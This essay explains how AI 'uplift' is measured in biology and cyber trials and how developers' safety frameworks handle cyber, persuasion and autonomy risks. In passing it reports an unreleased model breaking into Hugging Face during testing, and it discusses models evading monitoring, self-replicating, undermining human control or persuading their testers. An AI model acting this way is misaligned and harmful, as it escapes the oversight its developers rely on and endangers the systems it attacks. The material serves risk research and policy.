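# Uplift beyond biology: applying the concept to cyber, persuasion and autonomy risks from AI

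## What does uplift mean, and how was it measured for biological weapons?

In AI risk assessment, uplift is the extra ability to do a task, usually a harmful one, that a person gains from access to an AI model. Biosecurity researchers and AI companies developed the idea around the worry that a chatbot might coach someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Analysts have since applied it to hacking, persuasion and influence operations, and AI systems that act largely on their own.

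Whatever the field, uplift is a comparison. If a model explains a laboratory technique to someone who would have found the same explanation in a textbook ten minutes later, the uplift is ten minutes at most, however alarming the transcript looks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack that comes from the model, over and above what public tools allow. In terms of probabilities:

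$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person with the AI}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{same person at baseline})$$

The baseline is the situation without the AI under assessment. In the biology trials described below, it was ordinary internet access without AI tools. Including the AI models attackers already have in the baseline would change the measured uplift.

Uplift can also be expressed as the ratio of the same two probabilities, which can give quite a different impression. If one person's chance of success rises from 1% to 3% and another's rises from 40% to 42%, both gain two percentage points, but the ratio is 3 for the first person and 1.05 for the second. The difference gives the expected number of extra successes per hundred attempts, while the ratio better shows how much an obstacle has shrunk when success is rare. Neither is much use when nearly everyone eventually succeeds,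 so time saved is a better measure in that case.

Risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm each success does. Suppose that $N$ people attempt an attack in a year, each with a chance $p_0$ of success at baseline and $p_1$ with the model, and that each success does harm $H$. The absolute risk is the total expected harm, $N p_1 H$. The marginal risk is the part that the model adds relative to the baseline, $N(p_1 - p_0)H$. (This assumes that all the attackers use the model, and that the model changes neither how many people try nor how much harm a success does.) As a hypothetical example, if ten people attempt an attack each year and the model triples each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected number of successful attacks a year rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If nobody attempted an attack, the uplift would be just as large but the marginal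 risk would be zero.

People easily confuse these quantities. In an early trial at RAND, an American research organisation, researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the trial used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). The RAND team concluded that such models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that this may overstate the result, because the trial tested only the ability to produce a plan. That objection seems right, because the quality of a plan is one input to the chance of success, which is itself only one input to risk.

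### Why biology suited the idea

Biology was unusually well suited to measuring uplift this way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI*, the genetic sequences of tens of thousands of human viruses are already widely available, and advances in DNA synthesis make it theoretically possible for a radicalised individual to recreate one. It describes knowledge of laboratory techniques as the greatest remaining barrier. If so, a language model might supply what the attacker lacks. Researchers could take a person who already wanted to cause harm, hold everything else constant, and ask whether the model lowered the barrier. Harvard's Belfer Center calls this lowering of the barrier the most immediate misuse risk where AI meets biology.

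How much a model can lower the barrier depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Much of what a working biologist knows is tacit, learned through practice and rarely written into a protocol. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares the training of biologists to that of plumbers or surgeons, who learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that even written protocols are hard to reproduce elsewhere, because local water, reagents and equipment differ from those in the original laboratory. The article therefore disputes the argument that AI tools can overcome the barrier with stepwise instructions and troubleshooting.

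A novice can describe a failed culture to a chatbot, or upload a photograph of it, and ask what to change, which isn't possible with a printed protocol. Finding out whether the answers are good enough to replace a supervisor's requires experiments in which people do the lab work.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Researchers cannot observe the same person's first attempt at a task both with and without AI, so they randomise. They recruit a pool of people, randomly assign some of them AI access, and compare the success rates of the two groups, which should be alike on average in everything else. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describe human uplift studies as measuring how access to an AI system affects human performance relative to a control group. They concede that the name is a misnomer, because some of the studies find no improvement. They interviewed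 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, of which 15 were randomised and six concerned biology. The median study had 110 participants, which is a respectable size for an experiment on people but small if few of them succeed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first of these trials. The trial is now dated, because it tested GPT-4 without browsing or other tools. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from.

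Access to the model raised the mean accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but saved no time. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if nothing else had been measured. The trial can't show whether experts gain more from AI than students do, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

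Two of OpenAI's side remarks have held up better than its scores. The first is that the usual significance tests guard against false alarms, but for a warning system, missing a real danger may be a far worse error. The second is that dangerous information was easier to find online than the researchers had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare, so the bottleneck is more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise. A test of written answers may therefore measure uplift on a part of the job that isn't the hardest.

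By 2025 the models had improved a great deal, and they clearly helped novices with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

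Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, so the odds rose about fourfold, from 5/95 to roughly 17/83. Accuracy itself was around 12 percentage points higher with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The effect is large by all three measures. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 0.277, against 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for experts who had only the internet.

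On a long virology design task, the AI group did no better than the control group (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because every participant received the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. Uplift depends on what the baseline already includes. On many of the other benchmarks, a model working alone beat the novices who were using models, so the novices seem to have lowered the model's performance on those tasks. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model alone scored 0.492 and the novices with AI scored 0.253.

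### At the bench

The largest laboratory trial used models of the same generation but had very different results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models beforehand.

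Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without protocols or teachers, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks imitated the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

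Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, or 5.2%. Five of the 76 with only the internet did, or 6.6%. So the uplift, taken at face value, was slightly negative:

$$5.2\% - 6.6\% = -1.4 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{5.2\%}{6.6\%} \approx 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points for the difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. At the top of the range, AI would have at least doubled a novice's chance of finishing. One more success in the AI group would have brought the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

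Results on the separate tasks look somewhat more favorable to AI. The table combines success rates published by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, with effect estimates from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | +4.2 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
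| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Cell culture has by far the largest difference between the groups, but RNA measurement has the highest ratio because so few people in either group succeeded at it. No difference in the table is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on all but the last step of cloning.

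A group can be ahead at nearly every step without finishing ahead, partly because, as Active Site points out, the chance of completing a sequence is the product of the chances of completing its parts. If 40% of people pass each of three independent tasks without AI and 50% pass each with it, only 6.4% of the first group and 12.5% of the second would complete all three. In groups of this size, that means about five finishers against ten, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

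The trial had far fewer successes than planned. Its designers had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result on completion is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the best guess is that AI helped modestly.

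A sequence can also hide progress when a hard step blocks it, and here cloning and virus production each stopped most people. In cloning, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct DNA fragments, but only 12 produced the correct product. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. This largely contradicted the natural reading of the results, that novices knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the 12 successes give a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

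Choosing the fragments is purely computational, so a language model ought to be able to help, but the models of 2025 often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Tacit skill may still matter a good deal, since more than half of those 29 people failed anyway. But the trial is much weaker evidence for a lasting hands-on barrier than it first appeared, and its completion figures are for models that are now well out of date.

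### What the comparison takes for granted

In Gupta and colleagues' trial at Amazon, each participant received a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and motives, along with an assigned weapon type and target. The participant then planned the attack using either public tools or the model. Few of the other trials specify the scenario in this much detail, but all of them share the same three assumptions.

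A human attacker does the task and the AI helps, so it makes sense to ask how much better the attacker does the task with that help.

The attacker has the same goal with or without the model, and the model affects only the chance of achieving it.

The baseline, which is what the person could have done without the model, stays stable long enough for researchers to measure it and for the measurement to still be accurate when someone uses it.

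## How did uplift spread to cyber, persuasion and autonomy?

AI companies were looking for dangers beyond biology from early on. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for several "frontier risks": help with CBRN weapons, increased cyber risk, risks from the use of tools, and self-replication. The other concerns therefore did not grow out of biology, but the method of comparing people with and without the model did spread from there. It suited some domains much better than others. The word "uplift" spread separately and rather haphazardly.

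### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was one of the earliest safety frameworks, policies in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, with first proposing such policies.

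Most safety frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's original thresholds concerned autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, obtains resources and keeps running without human help. Uplift has no obvious meaning here, because the AI isn't helping anyone. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but does not automatically trigger stricter safeguards, in October 2024. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered justified those safeguards.

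OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, with four risk levels for each, from Low to Critical. OpenAI also sketched the tests it had in mind, with placeholders for the results. These sketches show fairly clearly what it expected to measure in each domain.

For biology, OpenAI planned much the same trial of written answers that it reported on in 2024, and the cyber tests had the same structure. Security professionals would look for flaws in badly configured web servers with and without GPT. Participants in a capture-the-flag hacking challenge would compete to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target system, with and without a version of ChatGPT that could run commands. These are plainly human uplift studies, although OpenAI did not use the word "uplift" for any of them.

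For persuasion, OpenAI planned to compare how far the model's writing and human writing changed people's political beliefs or their donations to a charity. The participants in such a test are the targets, and nobody plays the attacker, so it shows whether a model persuades better than a person does but not how much a propagandist would gain from having one. OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the level of human content that a model could produce at almost no cost, so much of the danger under this definition comes from the low price. It compared a Medium model to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

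Most of the autonomy tests had no comparison. OpenAI would record how often the model succeeded in buying server space, completing a freelance job, or breaking through the defences around its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Even for cyber, the definition of the High risk level soon left out the human attacker. A model reached Medium if it made human operators much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling the time they saved. It reached High if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human intervention, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. An experiment on people could therefore show that a model had reached Medium, but not High. In biology, by contrast, both ways of reaching High involved helping a person, and full automation appeared only at Critical.

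### Uplift as a test for whole domains

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging openly released models by their marginal risk compared with existing technology, and applied this analysis to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk in many cases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since used the term "marginal risk" in their frameworks, mainly in clauses about what to do when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

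In February 2025 Google revised its framework, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs. Amazon reused its weapons wording almost unchanged for its cyber threshold. This wording reasonably describes a model that advises a hacker, but it fits less well when the model does the hacking.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced explicit criteria for which dangers the company would track. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or cannot feasibly repair it. Finally, it must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.

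The "net new" criterion is in effect an uplift test for a whole domain, applied before anyone tests a particular model. It is broader than the comparison in the biology trials, because a model could meet the criterion by making attacks far cheaper or far more numerous, even if it raised no individual's chance of success.

OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, and that its reports on model capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. These acknowledgements concern how the frameworks are organised, so they don't show who first extended the word "uplift" from one domain to another.

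### High and Critical capability

OpenAI also cut its four levels to two. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, while those with Critical capability also need them during development. For Critical capability, the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards would be.

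The distinction changes what uplift can measure. On an existing pathway, some attackers succeed without the model, so the baseline chance of success, $p_0$, is above zero and it makes sense to ask how much the model raises it. On an entirely new pathway, $p_0$ is roughly zero. The ratio $p_1/p_0$ then has no useful value, and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk:

$$N(p_1 - p_0)H \approx N(p_1 - 0)H = N p_1 H$$

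A control group would add little in that case because nobody in it would succeed. Researchers would mostly want to know whether the model can do the task at all.

The line between High and Critical is less clear than this suggests. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. That novice may have had almost no chance of success before, so the pathway is "existing" only because other people could already follow it. OpenAI also rates automation differently across domains. A model that completes the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention is Critical, while one that automates whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets is only High. Removing the human therefore does not by itself make a pathway new in OpenAI's sense, and what does is a matter of judgment.

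In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the higher level, Critical cyber capability. It said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

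Between the two announcements, OpenAI decided to replace the framework itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dates to 2023, no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The reasons were Astra's capability and an incident during testing in which a different unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A framework built around attackers who get help from a model is poorly suited to incidents in which the model itself breaks in.

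### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The 2025 revision removed persuasion, which had been one of the four original categories. OpenAI said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigated influence operations by its users. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where digital content came from. It said persuasion did not fit the new criteria, but did not specify which one it failed.

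The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he recalls that OpenAI's Critical level for persuasion had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He doubts that society could cope with such a model. The only criterion he could find for excluding persuasion was "instantaneous or irremediable", which he traces to Meta. He partly accepts this criterion, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent to prepare for. But persuasion may keep people from correcting it, because those a model has convinced will not want to undo the result, and a sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not persuasive.

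Mowshowitz is probably right that "net new" was not the obstacle. A fall in cost can satisfy that criterion, and in 2023 OpenAI feared that persuasive models would cause one. But severity may have mattered more than he allows. A manipulated election has no death toll or repair bill, so it is hard to place on a scale that starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Mowshowitz's argument about irreversibility is most convincing for extreme persuasive ability, and much less so for a chatbot that writes decent op-eds. OpenAI could have responded to both points by keeping a Critical threshold for persuasion and dropping the lower levels. It would then have tracked the danger he describes while leaving ordinary propaganda to its usage rules.

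### Autonomy and the return of manipulation

OpenAI split the old autonomy category in the same revision. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with its own thresholds. Autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. It made this choice because it considered the threat models, or accounts of how the harm would happen, not mature enough.

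Mowshowitz objected to this too. He argued that autonomy was improving quickly and that a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested models were close to being able to replicate themselves. He also rejected preparing only for threats that one can describe in detail. This second objection concerns more than the choice of categories, because measuring uplift requires a fairly detailed scenario. Evaluators must decide what counts as success before they can compare success with and without a model.

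The cyber category still covers some autonomy risks. OpenAI reasoned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitoring and restrictions. A High cyber rating therefore calls for safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the cyber one.

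Regulation brought manipulation back as a risk category. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI adopts the four risks listed in the Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's description of cyber and CBRN risks fits the concept of uplift, because it covers lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve. That includes help for both novices and experts. Manipulation is defined as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition includes a barrier that the AI lowers.

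OpenAI set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring models after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing them beforehand. So although manipulation has returned as a category, OpenAI's view of how to handle it has hardly changed since 2025.

### How the wording compares

The table compares Google's April 2026 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 framework with OpenAI's from April 2025, the version OpenAI used to rate Astra.

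| Domain | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "CBRN uplift": helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does all the work itself | Helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, or replaces scarce experts in developing new ones |
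| Cyber | "Cyber uplift": helps with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm on a severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: attacks well-defended systems in new ways without human help | No threshold |
| Persuasion | "Harmful manipulation" (exploratory): substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No threshold since 2025 | No threshold |
| AI research | "ML R&D acceleration" and "ML R&D automation" | "AI Self-improvement" | "Automated R&D" |
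| Autonomy | "Stealth and Situational Awareness": might significantly undermine human control | Research categories only | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings": could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe |

Not every leading developer has a cyber threshold. Anthropic has none for cyber or persuasion. It intends its policy to cover only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other concerns elsewhere, for example in its rules for users.

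A company can use the concept of uplift without using the word. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its 2026 thresholds do not use the word, but the one for novel weapons explicitly compares what a well-funded team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A model meets the threshold if the team could use it to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

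OpenAI, by contrast, added uplift to its cyber threshold. The 2025 threshold for High cyber capability describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating them from end to end. The corresponding tier in the 2026 governance framework repeats most of that sentence but adds that the model "provides substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks. This specifies who benefits, but the model described still largely carries out attacks by itself.

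Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the word "uplift" more systematically. It appears in the thresholds for weapons and cyber, where a person mounts an attack with the model's help. The manipulation threshold omits the word but keeps the idea of additional expected harm, and a footnote specifies that "additional" in all these misuse thresholds means relative to a world without generative AI. The manipulation threshold describes how the model affects the people who interact with it, regardless of who uses it or why, rather than how it helps someone cause harm.

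For research acceleration, Google compares the pace of AI progress with historical rates, so there is still a baseline but no attacker. A model reaches the stealth threshold, which involves neither a baseline nor an attacker, when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

The difference also affects how Google decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. For weapons, cyber and manipulation risks, Google may consider what other public models can already do, because one more model with similar capabilities probably adds little risk. For AI research and misalignment risks, it leaves that factor out and considers the model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

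## Does access to AI make people better at hacking?

Human uplift studies suit hacking about as well as biology, and in some ways better. Researchers can cheaply and legally give volunteers a deliberately vulnerable computer to break into, and can tell at once whether a volunteer has retrieved the data hidden on it. The volunteers also use real attack techniques, whereas biology trials have to substitute harmless materials for dangerous ones.

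Meta ran an early study with Llama 3 405B, a model it released in July 2024, and reported it in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice machine with search engines but no language model, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining administrator rights.

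With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without help. Since everyone worked without the model first, practice could explain some or all of the novices' gain. But some volunteers were short of time in the second hour because they had meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, both of which could have hidden some of its benefit. The study's design can't show which bias was larger. One expert was reassured that the AI was "as bad as I am" at the task, which was probably a fair assessment in 2024 but is of little use for judging current models.

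### The RAND trial

The best evidence from human participants comes from a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI tools and half did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND was interested in attackers below expert level, so it sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

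The trial used three attack chains, sequences of tasks that together make up a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, taking over an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

AI access did not clearly increase the number of people who completed a whole chain. On the two harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. None of these differences was statistically significant.

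An increase of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial was too small to establish it. Suppose 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and 48% of the first group and 30% of the second finished. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, which is compatible with AI having no effect or more than doubling a novice's chance of finishing.

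The comparison between tiers is weaker still. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern from other studies in which AI narrows the skill gap by helping less skilled people more. The evidence for this is the 13-point difference between the two tiers' gains (18 − 5). With groups of the size above, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly 30 points either way, so although skill-levelling is a reasonable guess, this trial hardly tests it.

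The speed figures have a different problem, because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they probably did so slowly, which made the AI group's average slower. The true speedup for any given person could therefore be larger than 2.2 times. It could also be smaller, since the number of finishers was limited and a few unusually fast ones could change the average a lot.

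### Why the hard chains show so little

When nearly everyone fails, a trial has little power, meaning little chance of detecting an effect that exists. If all 157 people attempted a hard chain that nobody can finish without AI, with about 78 in each group, at least six people with AI would have to finish for the difference to be significant under a standard test (Fisher's exact test). If AI raised the true chance of success from zero to 5%, about four people would be expected to finish, and the trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

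A rise from zero to 5% could matter a lot outside the laboratory, where many people can try and each can try repeatedly. So the results on the hard chains show that the chatbots of 2025 did not make complex attacks easy for non-experts, but provide very little evidence about whether they made such attacks occasionally possible.

Hong and colleagues had the same problem in their biology trial and partly overcame it by analysing intermediate steps, where more people succeed. RAND also analysed the steps within its chains, and those findings are probably the most useful part of the study.

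### Getting started and getting finished

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which access to AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in the chain.

Onboarding uplift and execution uplift have quite different effects on someone's chance of finishing, because the chances of passing each step multiply, as they did in the biology trial. Someone with a 70% chance of passing each of six steps has a 12% chance of finishing. Onboarding uplift that raises only the first step to 90% brings the total to 15%. Execution uplift that raises every step to 80% brings it to 26%.

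AI may have helped at the later steps of the RAND trial too, even though the gains appeared early. AI access gets some people through the first step who would otherwise have dropped out, and these people are probably weaker than average. The AI group therefore has a larger share of weak participants at the second step than the control group, so its pass rate could be no higher even if AI helps everyone in it. Researchers could separate early uplift from later uplift by starting some participants halfway along the chain.

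Onboarding also affects how many people try to hack, which no trial of this kind can measure directly. Everyone in the RAND study had already agreed to spend hours trying to hack something. Outside the study, many people with a passing interest in hacking presumably give up at the first incomprehensible error message. A chatbot that gets them past that point raises the number of people who try as well as each person's chance of success. RAND accordingly recommends that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that company security teams prepare for attackers who persist longer.

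Two smaller studies fit the onboarding account. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one computer science student with no hacking experience for almost a year as she used an AI hacking tool. The tool lowered the barrier to entry mainly by giving her an overview and a structure to work in. However, this is a single case, and the student co-wrote the paper and had about six years of experience running computer systems.

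For the other study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 contestants in a live 24-hour capture-the-flag contest an assistant that ran on Claude models. They analysed 2,299 messages but had no control group, so the study can't measure uplift. It does show how people waste the help they get. Most contestants had said beforehand that they would work by trial and error with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, contestants typically ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

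On hard challenges, people with little hacking knowledge kept refining an approach that could never have worked. Some of the weakest teams just resubmitted the same challenge to the AI assistant and hoped for a better answer. That succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general. One contestant with no experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain things, and solved several challenges, but said afterwards that the greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

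Tang and colleagues also conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking skill. Among contestants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. However, they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Contestants with high AI expertise therefore had a fair amount of practice at hacking contests, which may explain their results as much as their skill with AI does.

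### Do strong hackers gain more than weak ones?

RAND's results hint that novices gain most. Data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, seem at first to suggest the opposite. In a 72-hour contest in November 2025, 120 teams using human-supervised AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. The company's March 2026 briefing for security executives, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, emphasises that the AI teams' speed advantage grew with skill. Teams with AI were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams across all teams that solved a challenge, and 4.1 times as fast among the top 5% of teams.

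The figures for solving challenges at all run in the opposite direction:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The claim that AI helped strong teams more than weak ones holds only for speed. On solve rates, AI seems to have helped weaker teams more, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Even the speed result is uncertain for ordinary teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower than human teams on average. Hack The Box's own web article, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

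The solve-rate pattern is weaker evidence of skill-levelling than it looks. Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, so its measure of skill is the contest result, which AI may have affected. Solve rates also can't exceed 100%. If the top human teams already solve 60% of the challenges, no rival can solve more than 1.67 times as many, so the ratio has to shrink towards the top of the ranking however much AI helps good hackers.

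The headline figure of 3.2 also depends on the method. It is an average of the ratios for separate challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if half of each group solves one challenge, and 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another, the ratios are 1 and 5. Their average is 3, although the AI teams solved only about 8% more overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports overall solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

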